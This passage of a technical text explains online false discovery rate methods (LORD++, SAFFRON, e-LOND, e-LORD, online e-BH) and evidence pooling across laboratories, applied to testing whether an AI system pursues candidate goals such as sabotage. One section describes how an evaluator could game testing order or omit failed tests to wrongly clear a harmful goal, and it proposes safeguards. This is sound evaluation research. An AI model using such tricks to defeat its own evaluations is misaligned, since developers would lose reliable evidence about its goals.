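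Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, improved a later version of LORD. Their rule, LORD++, remembers every rejection instead of only the latest. Let W₀ be the starting wealth, τₖ the position of the k-th rejection, and γ₁, γ₂, … a non-increasing sequence that adds up to one. The level for the t-th goal is

αₜ = W₀γₜ + (α − W₀)γₜ₋τ₁ + α(γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …),

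where the sum includes only rejections before t.

The rule keeps the sum of the levels used so far at or below α times the number of rejections, or at or below α if there have been none. Each true goal adds at most its level to the expected number of false rejections, so the sum of the levels is a cautious estimate of that number. A second rejection makes another α available for later tests because it raises the limit from α to 2α. The first makes only α − W₀ available because the FDR formula divides by one whether there are no rejections or one.

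### Eight goals tested with LORD++

This example uses α = 5%, W₀ = 2.5% and γⱼ = 1/(j(j + 1)), so the sequence begins 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20.

| Goal | Test level | p-value | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 20% | No |
| 2 | 0.42% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 3 | 1.46% | 1% | Yes |
| 4 | 3.04% | 40% | No |
| 5 | 1.13% | 2% | No |
| 6 | 0.60% | 55% | No |
| 7 | 0.38% | 0.2% | Yes |
| 8 | 2.76% | 8% | No |

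The level for the fourth goal, for example, is the sum of 2.5%/20 from the starting wealth, 2.5%/6 from the rejection two places earlier and 5%/2 from the rejection just before it. Without new rejections, the level falls to 0.38% by the seventh goal. The fifth goal's p-value of 2% is too large for its level, but the evaluator would have rejected that goal if it had come one place earlier.

The eight levels add up to about 11%. Dividing this total by the three rejections gives an estimated false rejection share of 3.7%, which is within the 5% limit. If the evaluator had divided 5% in the same proportions without any rewards, the level for the eighth goal would have been 0.07%.

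The sequence γ determines how quickly the levels fall. The default that Ramdas and colleagues suggest for LORD++ spreads the wealth over a much longer stream and would test the first goal at a level of about 0.125%.

### SAFFRON

LORD++ counts the level of every test as a possible source of false rejections, even though a false goal hypothesis cannot produce one. If most of the goals are false, the estimate is much too high. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, correct for this by estimating how much of the spending went on true hypotheses. They choose a cut-off λ, normally 1/2, and replace the sum of the levels with

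the sum of αⱼ/(1 − λ) over the tests with p-values above λ.

With λ = 1/2, the estimate counts a level twice if the p-value is above 50% and ignores it otherwise. A true hypothesis typically has a p-value above 50% half the time, so its level counts once on average, while a false hypothesis seldom has a p-value that large. In the example with eight goals, only the sixth p-value is above 50%, which suggests that little of the total level was used on true hypotheses.

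SAFFRON sets its levels with the LORD++ formula multiplied by 1 − λ, except that the sequence γ does not advance after a p-value of λ or less. The levels never exceed λ. With the same settings, SAFFRON tests the first of the eight goals at 0.63%, half the LORD++ level. But it tests the fifth at 2.5% and rejects it, making four rejections in total.

In simulations with 1,000 independent measurements, SAFFRON's advantage over LORD++ and alpha-investing grew with the share of false hypotheses. This is encouraging for cases where the evaluator expects most candidate goals to be false.

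### What the methods assume about dependence

Most of these guarantees require more than an ordinary valid p-value. If a goal hypothesis is true, its test must reject it with probability at most αⱼ even given the earlier decisions that determined αⱼ. In the table, "valid given" refers to this condition.

| Method | Error limited | Condition on the p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing α in advance | FWER | Any dependence |
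| Alpha-investing | mFDR | Valid given earlier decisions |
| LOND | FDR and mFDR | Valid given the number of earlier rejections |
| LOND with a correction | FDR | Any dependence |
| LORD++ and SAFFRON | mFDR | Valid given earlier decisions |
| LORD++ and SAFFRON | FDR | Independent, or valid given earlier decisions and positively dependent |

For SAFFRON, the earlier decisions include which p-values were at or below λ. The result for positive dependence is from Fisher (2022), *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence*.

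Tests on shared episodes can easily violate the condition. Suppose two goal hypotheses are true and their p-values, computed from the same episodes, are always equal. If the evaluator rejects the first at a level of 1%, the second p-value is also at most 1%, so the evaluator will certainly reject the second goal at any level of 1% or more. The condition requires the probability of that rejection to be no higher than the level.

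The condition is strict. Fisher shows that, unless a continuous p-value is needlessly large, it can be valid given the earlier information only if it is independent of the information that set its test level. An evaluator who keeps reusing the same episodes therefore cannot rely on positive dependence to meet the condition.

Fisher describes working in batches as a remedy. An evaluator could collect new episodes each month, test that month's goals on them, and set the levels using only the results of earlier months. If the system keeps no memory between months, LORD++ then controls the mFDR however the tests within a month are related. Controlling the FDR still requires positive dependence within the month, which is doubtful when the tasks make the system choose between goals.

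LOND's correction for arbitrary dependence divides βᵢ by the factor that the BY correction uses for i hypotheses, which is 4.28 for the fortieth goal. On prostate cancer data on 12,600 genes, corrected LOND made 203 rejections, while BH with its own correction made 459 because it could use all the p-values at once.

Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, simulated the effect of ignoring dependence. With 1,000 correlated measurements and a 5% limit, SAFFRON's FDR reached about 8%, while LOND and the LORD rules stayed within the limit. With 50 measurements, SAFFRON also stayed within it. Among rules valid under any dependence, a plain Bonferroni correction on 50 hypotheses found more of the false hypotheses than corrected LOND or LORD, unless at least about 40% were false. The more elaborate rules may therefore gain little for a few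 dozen goals tested on shared episodes. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, consider independence and positive dependence rare in practice, and use e-values to relax these conditions.

Grandhi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* that limiting the FDR after every fixed number of tests does not guarantee the same limit when the results determine when to stop adding goals. Under Fisher's conditions, LORD++ and SAFFRON still control the FDR for some stopping rules that depend on the results, including stopping after a set number of rejections.

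### Running out of wealth

A long run of tests without rejections can use up almost all the wealth available for testing later goals, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. If an alpha-investing evaluator risks a tenth of the remaining wealth on each test, the wealth never reaches zero, but 40 tests without a rejection leave only 1.5% of the starting amount. In the LORD++ example, after 39 tests without a rejection, the fortieth goal would be tested at a level of 0.0015%, so the evaluator could reject it only with extremely strong evidence.

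Failing to reject these goals does not necessarily mean that the system pursues all of them. A test with too few episodes to reject a goal the system doesn't pursue uses up as much alpha-wealth as a test with enough episodes at the same level. The evaluator should therefore work out beforehand how many episodes each test needs, and run the test only when there is enough money to collect them.

Ramdas and colleagues propose a different error rate for LORD++ and similar rules, in which older rejections count for less. With a discount of 5% per test, a rejection made 40 tests ago has only 13% of its original weight. An evaluator who has run out of wealth can pause until the old rejections carry almost no weight, then start afresh. This may suit a company that runs website experiments indefinitely, but it suits a list of excluded goals less well, because an old mistake about a harmful goal is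 as serious as a new one.

Setting a maximum length for the list is usually a better protection. With LOND and 40 places, every goal has a level of at least 0.125%. In Robertson and Wason's simulations of 50 hypotheses, this version of LOND found more false hypotheses than LORD++ or SAFFRON when fewer than about 40% were false. Above that proportion, LORD++ found more than LOND. The evaluator can extend the list later by dividing the unspent part of α among more goals. If 30 of the 40 places are full and the evaluator wants 30 more tests instead of ten, the base level for each remaining goal falls from 0.125% to 0.042%.

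### How the order of testing can be abused

Testing the least plausible goals first is legitimate if the evaluator chooses the order from prior knowledge. Early rejections then raise the significance levels for later tests, but these higher levels can make it far too easy to reject a goal that the system does pursue.

Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a harmful goal in a model, and first tests 20 absurd goals and rejects them all. With alpha-investing, the wealth grows from 0.0475 to 1.0475, enough to test the harmful goal at a level of 51%. If the model does pursue that goal, the evaluator may wrongly reject it about half the time. The FDR would be only about 2.4%, because the error, when it occurs, is one of 21 rejections.

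Similar tricks work on other rules. With the settings used earlier, SAFFRON would test the harmful goal at 25%. Grandhi and colleagues give a rule for independent p-values and a known number of tests. It would test the last of 40 goals at 68% if the evaluator had rejected the other 39.

LORD++ never sets a level above α, because each term in its formula uses a different member of a sequence that sums to one. LOND has the same property if the βᵢ never increase. Alpha-investing and SAFFRON remain valid when the evaluator caps every level at α, which limits each true goal's chance of rejection to at most α. An evaluator can still use absurd goals to raise the level for a harmful goal up to that cap, so harmful goals should have a separate list and budget.

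Sorting the goals by p-value before testing them is worse, because it invalidates the guarantee. If 40 goal hypotheses are true and their tests are independent, the smallest p-value is at or below 1.25% about 40% of the time. An evaluator who puts that goal first in the LORD++ example has about a 40% chance of a false rejection on the first test, instead of 1.25%. Leaving failed tests out of the record has a similar effect, because the omitted tests use none of the error budget. To prevent both, the evaluator can enter each goal in a public log before scoring any behaviour against it, and test the goals in the order of the log.

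## Testing goals as they are proposed with e-values

The more powerful online rules for p-values require the p-values to be independent or positively dependent, which is seldom the case when tests share episodes. Some online rules for e-values work under any dependence. As in the previous section, the examples with goals are invented and the goals overlap.

### The e-LOND rule

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, introduced e-LOND, which uses the same levels as LOND but tests e-values. Before testing starts, the evaluator gives the t-th goal a fixed share γₜ of the error budget, and the shares add up to at most one. If Rₜ₋₁ is the number of goals rejected before the t-th test, the level is

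αₜ = αγₜ(Rₜ₋₁ + 1),

and the evaluator rejects the goal if its e-value is at least 1/αₜ.

Suppose α = 10% and the list has ten places with a share of 0.1 each. The threshold is then 100/(R + 1), where R is the number of rejections so far.

| Goal | E-value | Threshold | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | No |
| 3 | 400 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.9 | 33.3 | No |
| 5 | 60 | 33.3 | Yes |
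| 6 | 19 | 25 | No |
| 7 | 3 | 25 | No |
| 8 | 26 | 25 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.2 | 20 | No |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | No |

These are the ten e-values from the earlier e-BH example. e-LOND rejects the same four goals as e-BH, but it tests each goal without using the e-values of later goals.

The corresponding rule for p-values is r-LOND, the version of LOND corrected for arbitrary dependence. Applied to the reciprocals of these e-values, it would reject only the goals with e-values of 120 and 400.

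An evaluator who has p-values for some goals and e-values for others can convert only the p-values to e-values. Xu and Ramdas give a conversion that makes e-LOND reject the same goals as r-LOND. For the third goal in the example, a p-value up to 0.55% becomes an e-value of 100, one up to 1.09% becomes 50, and one up to 1.64% becomes 33.3. A p-value above 1.64% cannot lead to a rejection.

### Why e-LOND needs no assumption about dependence

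Let R be the number of rejections when someone looks at the list, and let Eᵢ be the e-value of goal i.

1. If the evaluator has rejected goal i, then R is at least Rᵢ₋₁ + 1, because e-LOND never withdraws a rejection. If the goal is true, its contribution to the share of false rejections is therefore 1/R ≤ 1/(Rᵢ₋₁ + 1).

2. The evaluator rejected the goal because Eᵢ ≥ 1/(αγᵢ(Rᵢ₋₁ + 1)), which rearranges to 1/(Rᵢ₋₁ + 1) ≤ αγᵢEᵢ.

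3. A goal that is not rejected contributes zero, which is also at most αγᵢEᵢ. Adding up over the true goals gives

 share of false rejections ≤ α × (sum of γᵢEᵢ over the true goals).

4. Each true goal's e-value has an expectation of at most one, so

 FDR ≤ α × (sum of γᵢ over the true goals) ≤ α.

As in the proof for e-BH, the inequality in step 3 holds in every possible outcome, so the e-values can be related in any way. The inequality also holds at all times simultaneously. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024) use this in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* to prove that the expected value of the highest share of false rejections ever reached is at most α. The evaluator can therefore stop adding goals at any time, for any reason.

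P-values give a weaker guarantee here. For an online version of BH with independent p-values, Fischer and colleagues bound the FDR at such stopping times by α(1 + ln(1/α)), which is about 20% when α is 5%. They prove the bound is nearly exact for small α.

Each e-value must still be valid for its own goal, so a goal suggested by the system's behaviour normally still needs new episodes.

### Why the order of testing matters

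If the evaluator had tested the same ten goals in ascending order of e-value, the threshold would have stayed at 100 for the first nine, and e-LOND would have rejected only the last two, with e-values of 120 and 400. The goals with e-values of 26 and 60 would have survived because the evaluator would have tested them before any rejection lowered the threshold.

The evaluator should therefore start with the goals that prior knowledge suggests are easiest to reject, such as those that training penalised directly. After nine rejections, the threshold for the tenth goal is only 10. No threshold can fall below 1/α if the shares never increase from one goal to the next, so each true goal has at most an α chance of being rejected. The evaluator should still keep harmful goals on a separate list.

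With equal shares, the FDR guarantee would hold even if the evaluator sorted the goals after seeing their e-values, because every rejected goal would still meet the e-BH condition. Sorting this way would break the guarantee if the shares were unequal, because the evaluator could always give the largest share to the goal with the largest e-value.

Unequal shares are necessary when the list has no maximum length. A common choice is γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)). In the original order, this raises the fifth goal's threshold from 33.3 to 100, and e-LOND rejects only two goals.

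### Carrying unspent budget forward

Zhang and colleagues criticise e-LOND because it fixes the shares in advance. Their e-LORD rule spends a fraction ωₜ of the remaining budget on each test:

αₜ = ωₜ × (α − sum of αⱼ/(Rⱼ₋₁ + 1) over the earlier tests) × (Rₜ₋₁ + 1).

The first bracket is the unspent budget. With α = 10% and ω = 0.1, the first test uses 0.01 and leaves 0.09. The second uses 0.009 and leaves 0.081. If the first test rejected its goal, the last factor is 2, so the second test has level 2 × 0.009 = 0.018.

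Unlike in alpha-investing, a rejection in e-LORD adds nothing to the budget. LORD++ divides the sum of all earlier levels by the current number of rejections, so each new rejection reduces the share of the budget that earlier tests have used. e-LORD divides each level by a number fixed at the time of the test, so the share used by that test never falls. Zhang and colleagues chose this because, when e-values are strongly correlated, one false rejection makes another more likely, and returning some of the budget after the first would increase that risk by raising later levels. Earlier rejections still raise later levels through the factor Rₜ₋₁ + 1.

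The evaluator can vary ω as results come in. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising it after a failure to reject and lowering it after a rejection, by amounts that shrink over time. In the original stream, with ω starting at 0.1 and adjustments that halve each time, e-LORD rejects three goals. It does not reject the goal with an e-value of 26, because the threshold for that goal is 45 instead of 25. About 37% of the budget is left after the tenth goal, which is useful only if the evaluator thinks of more goals.

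If the evaluator fixes the fractions in advance, e-LORD is the same as e-LOND with suitable shares. For example, if the evaluator always spends 1/n of the remaining budget when n goals are left to test, every goal gets an equal share.

e-SAFFRON charges only for tests with e-values below 1/λ, in return for a smaller starting budget of α(1 − λ). Zhang and colleagues use λ = 0.1, which makes tests with e-values of 10 or more free. A true goal's e-value reaches 10 at most 10% of the time, so the evaluator pays for at least 90% of tests of true goals on average. Six of the ten tests in the example would be free. The threshold for the goal with an e-value of 26 would fall from 45 to 33, which is still too high to reject it.

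### What e-LORD requires when goals share episodes

e-LORD and e-SAFFRON require conditional validity. If a goal hypothesis is true, its e-value must have an expectation of at most one given the earlier results that helped to set its level. e-LOND does not need this because its shares are constants. In step 4 of the proof, a constant share γᵢ can be taken outside the expectation of γᵢEᵢ. A share that depends on earlier results cannot, because it may be large exactly when Eᵢ tends to be large.

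Suppose three goals share episodes. The first is false, and the evaluator rejects it half the time. The other two are true. The second goal's e-value averages 2 when the evaluator rejects the first goal and is zero otherwise, while the third goal's e-value is zero after a rejection and averages 2 otherwise. Both average one overall, so both are valid. But if the evaluator allocates almost the whole budget to the second goal after a rejection, and to the third otherwise, the FDR can be nearly 20% when α is 10%. The rule for ω suggested by Zhang and colleagues changes the allocation much less, so the FDR would probably exceed α by less.

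The simplest way to meet the condition is to test each goal on new episodes, run after all the earlier decisions, with the system's memory cleared.

The monthly batches described for LORD++ are less demanding, if the evaluator sets the shares using only results from earlier months. Fischer and colleagues show that shares may depend on past data if the e-value is valid given those data. The factor Rₜ₋₁ + 1 can still include rejections from the current month. Unlike LORD++, this procedure controls the FDR however the goals within a month are related.

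### Reconsidering goals that survived

In the online e-BH procedure of Fischer and colleagues, later results can turn a non-rejection into a rejection but cannot undo a rejection. After each new goal, the evaluator finds the largest k for which at least k of the goals tested so far have e-values of at least 1/(kαγᵢ), and rejects those goals. With ten equal shares, the thresholds are 100/k, as in ordinary e-BH. Adding a goal never reduces the number of e-values that meet their thresholds at a given k, so the largest k never falls. Rerunning ordinary e-BH on a growing list could withdraw earlier rejections, just as rerunning BH can.

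In the ascending stream, neither e-LOND nor online e-BH rejects anything until the ninth goal. The table shows the e-values of the rejected goals at each stage.

| After goal | New e-value | Rejected by e-LOND | Rejected by online e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | None | None |
| 9 | 120 | 120 | 120, 60 |
| 10 | 400 | 120, 400 | 400, 120, 60, 26 |

Online e-BH ends with the same four goals as in the original order. With equal shares, its final list never depends on the order of testing. The FDR proof is almost the same as for e-LOND. Online e-BH rejects every goal that e-LOND rejects, and possibly more.

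Fischer and colleagues argue that changing a decision from non-rejection to rejection does little harm, since people seldom act on a non-rejection. The argument suits goals well, because a developer who cannot rule out sabotage keeps monitoring for it and can relax the monitoring if a later result leads to a rejection. If a rejection were withdrawn instead, the developer would already have relaxed the monitoring too soon.

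For decisions that cannot wait indefinitely, Fischer and colleagues describe e-TOAD, which gives each goal a deadline after which a decision not to reject it is final. If the goal with an e-value of 26 had a deadline just after the ninth test and the others had none, that goal would not be rejected and the final list would have three rejections.

Online e-BH is risky with unequal shares because it can reject a goal without evidence against it. If the first goal has a share of 1/2 and α is 10%, its threshold is 20/k, so after 20 rejections the evaluator would reject it with an e-value of 1. Equal shares prevent this, as does requiring every rejected goal to have an e-value of at least 1/α.

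### Improvements from 2026

*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives two methods that never reject fewer goals than e-LOND and also work under any dependence, provided the shares never increase. One intended use is an AI agent that proposes and tests hypotheses one after another, much as an automated evaluator might propose goals.

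Their first method, donation e-LOND, uses budget that e-LOND wastes on false goals. It transfers up to one unit of each earlier goal's e-value, weighted by that goal's share, to the goal being tested. From a rejected goal, it can transfer only what is not needed to keep that goal rejected. In the original stream with equal shares, the transfers from the first nine goals total 8.1 units, which lowers the tenth goal's threshold from 20 to 11.9. The tenth goal's e-value of 15 is then enough for a fifth rejection.

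The second method, closed e-LOND, adapts the condition from closed e-BH. It checks every set of goals that might be the true ones, using weighted sums of e-values instead of averages. It gives no improvement when the shares are equal but a large one when they decline. The table gives the number of rejections in the original stream.

| Shares | e-LOND | Donation e-LOND | Closed e-LOND |
|---|---|---|---|
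| Equal, ten places | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Xu and colleagues also apply donations to online e-BH, which would then reject seven of the ten goals in either order, including one with an e-value of only 8. All three methods can reject goals with e-values below 1/α, so they need the same minimum as closed e-BH when a goal is harmful.

### How the methods compare in simulations

The simulations use ordinary statistical data, not AI systems. LORD* is a p-value rule that counts only earlier rejections known to be independent of the current test.

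| Source | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Ramdas | 1,000 hypotheses with 200 observations each, dependent on nearby tests; FDR limit 30%; 500 runs | e-LOND found more false hypotheses than r-LOND throughout. It overtook LORD* once dependence reached about 250 places in each direction, or 150 with a weaker effect |
| Xu and Ramdas | Samples drawn without replacement, 10% to 90% of hypotheses false; FDR limit 5%; 500 runs | e-LOND found more than r-LOND throughout |
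| Zhang and colleagues | 500 correlated normal measurements, with a mean of 3 if the hypothesis is false; FDR limit 5% | e-LORD and e-SAFFRON found many more than e-LOND. SAFFRON with p-values far exceeded the limit |
| Fischer and colleagues | 1,000 normal measurements in correlated groups of 20; 100 runs | Online e-BH found more than e-LOND, with the larger gain when effects were weak |
| Xu and colleagues | 200 correlated normal measurements, with a mean of 3 if the hypothesis is false; FDR limit 10%; 200 runs | Donation and closed e-LOND both found more than e-LOND. Closed e-LOND's lead over donation e-LOND grew with the share of false hypotheses |

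When 40 goals all share the same episodes, LORD* would have to ignore every earlier rejection, so e-LOND is the natural choice. For the first design, e-LOND is also a better fit because that design's p-values are derived from e-values.

e-LOND can do badly with unsuitable e-values. Xu and Ramdas used it to select drugs likely to bind to an HIV protein, with an FDR limit of 50%, and it found fewer than r-LOND. Each e-value was either zero or a fixed amount that usually fell just short of the threshold. Randomised thresholds solved the problem.

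Two of the papers also looked for unusual periods in New York taxi demand. With a 10% limit, Zhang and colleagues made 47 discoveries with e-LORD, 46 with e-SAFFRON and 33 with e-LOND. Of these, 8.5%, 8.7% and 6.1% respectively fell outside known events such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues counted only discoveries within the known events, and found 16 with donation e-LOND, 10 with closed e-LOND and 8 with e-LOND. They treat this as an illustration, because they estimated the e-values from the data and the formal guarantee may not apply.

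e-LORD's advantage may be smaller for a short list of goals. Its comparisons with e-LOND involved hundreds or thousands of tests and did not give e-LOND equal shares over a short list, which is the option that rejected more goals in the example.

### Choosing a method

For a few dozen goals tested on shared episodes, online e-BH with equal shares seems the best default if non-rejections can remain provisional. If every decision must be final, e-LOND or donation e-LOND is a better choice. e-LORD makes more sense when the list of goals may keep growing and each batch gets new episodes.

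| Method | Input | Dependence allowed | Are decisions final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-LOND, donation e-LOND, closed e-LOND | E-values | Any | Yes |
| e-LORD, e-SAFFRON | E-values | Each e-value must be valid given the earlier results that set its level | Yes |
| Online e-BH | E-values | Any | Only rejections |
| e-TOAD | E-values | Any | Rejections at once, non-rejections at the deadline |
| r-LOND | P-values | Any | Yes |
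| LORD* | P-values | The evaluator must know which tests are dependent | Yes |

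## Pooling evidence from several laboratories

Several laboratories may each have too little evidence to reject a goal that they could reject together. How they can pool their evidence depends on whether they share running e-values or only lists of rejected goals, and on what each laboratory knew when it stopped collecting data. Statisticians developed these methods mainly for clinical trials and other ordinary studies, so the examples with goals are invented.

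### What has to match

Laboratories can pool evidence about a goal only if they test the same goal hypothesis on the same system. The system includes the model version and anything else that changes its behaviour, such as the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings.

Suppose one laboratory tests a model's March version and gets an e-value of 900 against goal k, while another tests the June version and gets 0.9. The product, 810, exceeds the threshold of 800 for 40 overlapping goals. But as with separate batteries, this rejects only the claim that both versions pursue k, which ter Schure and Grünwald call a global null hypothesis in *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021). All the evidence against k comes from the March version, so a developer about to release the June version still has no evidence that it doesn't pursue k.

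The wording of the hypothesis also matters. If one laboratory tests whether the system favours k in at least 70% of paired choices and another tests whether it does so in at least 60%, both hypotheses are true only if the rate is at least 70%. A pooled rejection therefore rules out a rate of at least 70%, but it does not rule out the second laboratory's hypothesis. If the rate were 65%, for example, the pooled rejection would be correct and that hypothesis would still be true.

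The laboratories should also agree on the behaviour model. If they use different models, a pooled rejection may only mean that one of the models is wrong. A shared model can also be wrong, in which case multiplying e-values across studies compounds the error, just as multiplying across episodes does. But the laboratories can use different rival predictions, and each may learn its rival prediction from earlier studies before starting its own.

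### Sharing running e-values

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies of the same question. In ALL-IN meta-analysis (short for Anytime Live and Leading INterim), the pooled e-value at any moment is the product of the studies' running e-values, even if some studies are unfinished. A study without data contributes a factor of 1. The evaluator rejects the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, or the higher threshold that a list of overlapping goals requires. Nobody has to decide in advance how many studies there will be.

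Suppose two laboratories have e-values of 25 and 6 against a goal they both tested, so the product is 150. A third laboratory would need an e-value of about 5.3 to bring the product to 800. At the typical growth rate in the earlier example of paired choices, that would take about nine choices. The third laboratory can use this estimate to decide whether a new study is worthwhile.

An inconclusive study can still add evidence to a pooled analysis. ter Schure and Grünwald recalculated the results of CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine trial, which had 83 infections in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group. The conventional analysis could not rule out an efficacy of only 30%, and it had used up its entire allowance for false rejections. The e-value against 30% efficacy was 1.84, and researchers could multiply it by the e-value from a later trial.

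### Why earlier results may influence later studies

Laboratories often decide what to study next by looking at what others have found. This is sensible, but it can bias a conventional meta-analysis, a problem called accumulation bias. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias can go in either direction. A false positive may attract further studies, and the meta-analysis will then include the false positive that prompted them. Conversely, researchers may see no need for more studies of a real effect if the first two agree, and run more only if they disagree. The resulting meta-analysis then always includes a false negative.

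Suppose laboratories keep adding studies of equal size until a conventional pooled test is significant at the 5% level. If the measurements are normally distributed, the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis within ten studies is about 19%.

With ALL-IN meta-analysis, the chance of a false rejection stays at or below α however many studies follow. The product of the studies' e-values is an e-process as long as each new factor has an expectation of at most one given everything known when the study began. It therefore stays valid even when earlier results determine whether studies start, continue or stop. By contrast, ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Safe Logrank Test* that Fisher's method of combining p-values fails when earlier results influence the decision to run a test.

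This guarantee covers the whole process, including cases where nobody runs a second study, but it does not apply separately to the studies that follow a striking result. If a CoinRun agent that pursues the coin misses it in the first level, the e-value is already 7, and the chance that it later reaches 20 can be as high as 7/20, or 35%. The overall error rate stays below 5% because such a start happens only 10% of the time.

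Multiplying e-values also requires the laboratories to collect new behaviour. If they share episodes, prompts or graders, they may have to average the e-values instead, using weights fixed in advance. They can reserve some weight for laboratories that might join later, and assign an e-value of 1 to any weight left unused.

### The first application

Researchers first used ALL-IN meta-analysis during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their project, ALL-IN-META-BCG-CORONA, tested whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG also protects against COVID-19. The analysis for healthcare workers combined seven trials. Before seeing any results, a steering committee set the threshold at 400, which corresponds to α = 0.25%, and chose a 20% reduction in the infection rate as the smallest effect of interest.

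Outside experts assessed each trial's risk of bias. The committee then decided whether to include the trial before anyone in the discussion knew its results. The statistician who handled the data did not attend these meetings. The committee put trials with elderly people into a separate meta-analysis because the vaccine might help one group and harm the other. An evaluator might separate conversations from long coding tasks for the same reason.

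No trial had finished by the end of 2020, but ter Schure and colleagues report that interim data from two of them, in South Africa and the Netherlands, were enough to conclude that the vaccine had no clinically relevant benefit for healthcare workers. Five of the seven trials stopped recruiting early. Disappointing results may have influenced those decisions, but the guarantee holds whether or not they did.

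### What the flexibility costs

A secondary analysis of the seven trials gave a hazard ratio of 0.98, meaning that the infection rate was 2% lower with the vaccine. The 95% confidence interval, which stays valid however often researchers update it, ran from 0.76 to 1.27. On a logarithmic scale, it extended about three standard errors on each side of the estimate, whereas a conventional interval extends 1.96 and would have run from 0.83 to 1.16. The 20% reduction that the committee cared about, a ratio of 0.8, lies inside the wider interval but outside the conventional one.

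Making the wider interval as narrow as the conventional one would take roughly 2.4 times as much data. On average, researchers need less data than this to reach a conclusion, because they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *The Safe Logrank Test* develops the test used in the BCG project. This test requires a larger planned sample than a conventional test, but early stopping keeps its expected sample size competitive.

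The extra width has no benefit if nothing depends on earlier results. Ter Schure and colleagues give the example of tecovirimat, a treatment for mpox. Researchers launched five trials under a common World Health Organization protocol, each independently of the others' results, and further trials were unlikely. A conventional meta-analysis is valid here and gives a narrower interval. Similarly, laboratories that agree in advance on the numbers of studies and episodes, and keep to them, could use a planned fixed analysis.

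### When laboratories have different information

An e-process can become invalid if the decision to stop uses information from outside its filtration, as in the earlier coin-toss example. This can happen when a coordinator follows two laboratories and can tell from one laboratory's record what the other is about to see.

For example, suppose two laboratories work through the same randomly ordered prompts and the second is one prompt ahead. The system always gives the same response to a given prompt, and it favours goal k on 70% of prompts. As before, each choice against k doubles an e-value and each choice for k multiplies it by 4/7. The coordinator stops both studies as soon as the second laboratory sees a choice for k. The first laboratory has then seen only choices against k, if it has seen any.

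If there were J choices against k before the first choice for k, the first laboratory's e-value is 2ᴶ and the second's is 2ᴶ × 4/7. The probability of each J is 0.3ᴶ × 0.7, so the expectations are:

- First laboratory: 0.7 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.
- Second laboratory: 1.75 × 4/7 = 1.

The average of the two e-values has an expectation of 1.375, so it is not a valid e-value. Averaging normally works under any dependence between the laboratories, but it fails here because the coordinator used the second laboratory's record to stop the first laboratory's study.

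Choe and Ramdas solve this problem with a method called adjust-then-combine:

1. Record the highest value each laboratory's e-process has reached.
2. Apply an adjuster to each of these maxima.
3. Average the results, using weights fixed in advance.

The average is an e-process even for a coordinator who sees all the records. A laboratory whose e-process is already valid given everyone's information needs no adjustment. In the example, only the first laboratory's e-value needs adjusting, and the second formula given earlier lowers its expectation from 1.75 to about 0.57. If each laboratory knows something the other does not, both e-processes need adjusting.

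Adjusting the e-values before combining them can weaken the evidence considerably. If two laboratories' e-values peak at 400 and 100, the adjusted values are 10.9 and 4.5, and their average is 7.7. Choe and Ramdas measured the loss in simulations that tested whether sequences of zeros and ones were random. Where the gap was largest, adjust-then-combine rejected the false hypothesis in 65% of runs, compared with 84% for the plain average, which is invalid. With larger departures from randomness, both methods rejected it every time.

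Laboratories can often avoid adjustment. If each laboratory decides when to stop based only on its own record, and they average the final e-values once, the plain average is valid. Adjustment is also unnecessary if the laboratories run new episodes on a fixed model with its memory cleared, under the conditions already given for adaptive testing.

When the laboratories need only a decision about one goal, they can use fixed thresholds, which require less evidence and still control false rejections even if information leaks between laboratories. By Ville's inequality, a true goal's e-value has at most a 1/60 chance of ever reaching 60 in each of three laboratories. The evaluator can therefore reject the goal at α = 5% if any of the three e-values ever reaches 60. For one laboratory's evidence alone to bring the average of the adjusted values to 20, its e-value would have to peak at about 4,100.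 Adjustment is therefore mainly useful when the evaluator needs a pooled e-value for a procedure such as e-BH.

### When laboratories publish only lists

Some laboratories may publish only the goals they tested, the goals they rejected and the limit on the false discovery rate (FDR). Ren, of the University of Pennsylvania, notes that teams testing the same hypotheses, perhaps on overlapping samples, may report different rejections, and that their lists are hard to merge while controlling the FDR without knowing how their statistics are related.

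One solution is to convert each list back into e-values. If a laboratory tested K goals at level α and rejected R of them, each rejected goal gets K/(αR) and every other goal gets zero. Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2025), in *Asymptotic and compound e-values*, call these compound e-values. Their expectations may individually exceed one, but the expectations for the true hypotheses add up to at most K. The proof is short:

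1. The compound e-values of the true goals add up to K/α times the share of false rejections.
2. The expected share is the FDR, which is at most α, so the expected sum is at most (K/α) × α = K.

The e-BH proof uses only this condition on the sum. Weighted averages of compound e-values also satisfy it, so the evaluator can average several lists and apply e-BH, whatever the dependence between the laboratories' data. The laboratories can use any rejection procedure that controls the FDR.

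Suppose two laboratories each test the same 40 overlapping goals at α = 5%. One rejects 5 goals, the other rejects 10, and 4 goals are on both lists. Each goal on the first list has a compound e-value of 40/(0.05 × 5) = 160, and each goal on the second has one of 40/(0.05 × 10) = 80. In each row of the table, the last two columns give the e-BH threshold for rejecting the goals in that row and the rows above.

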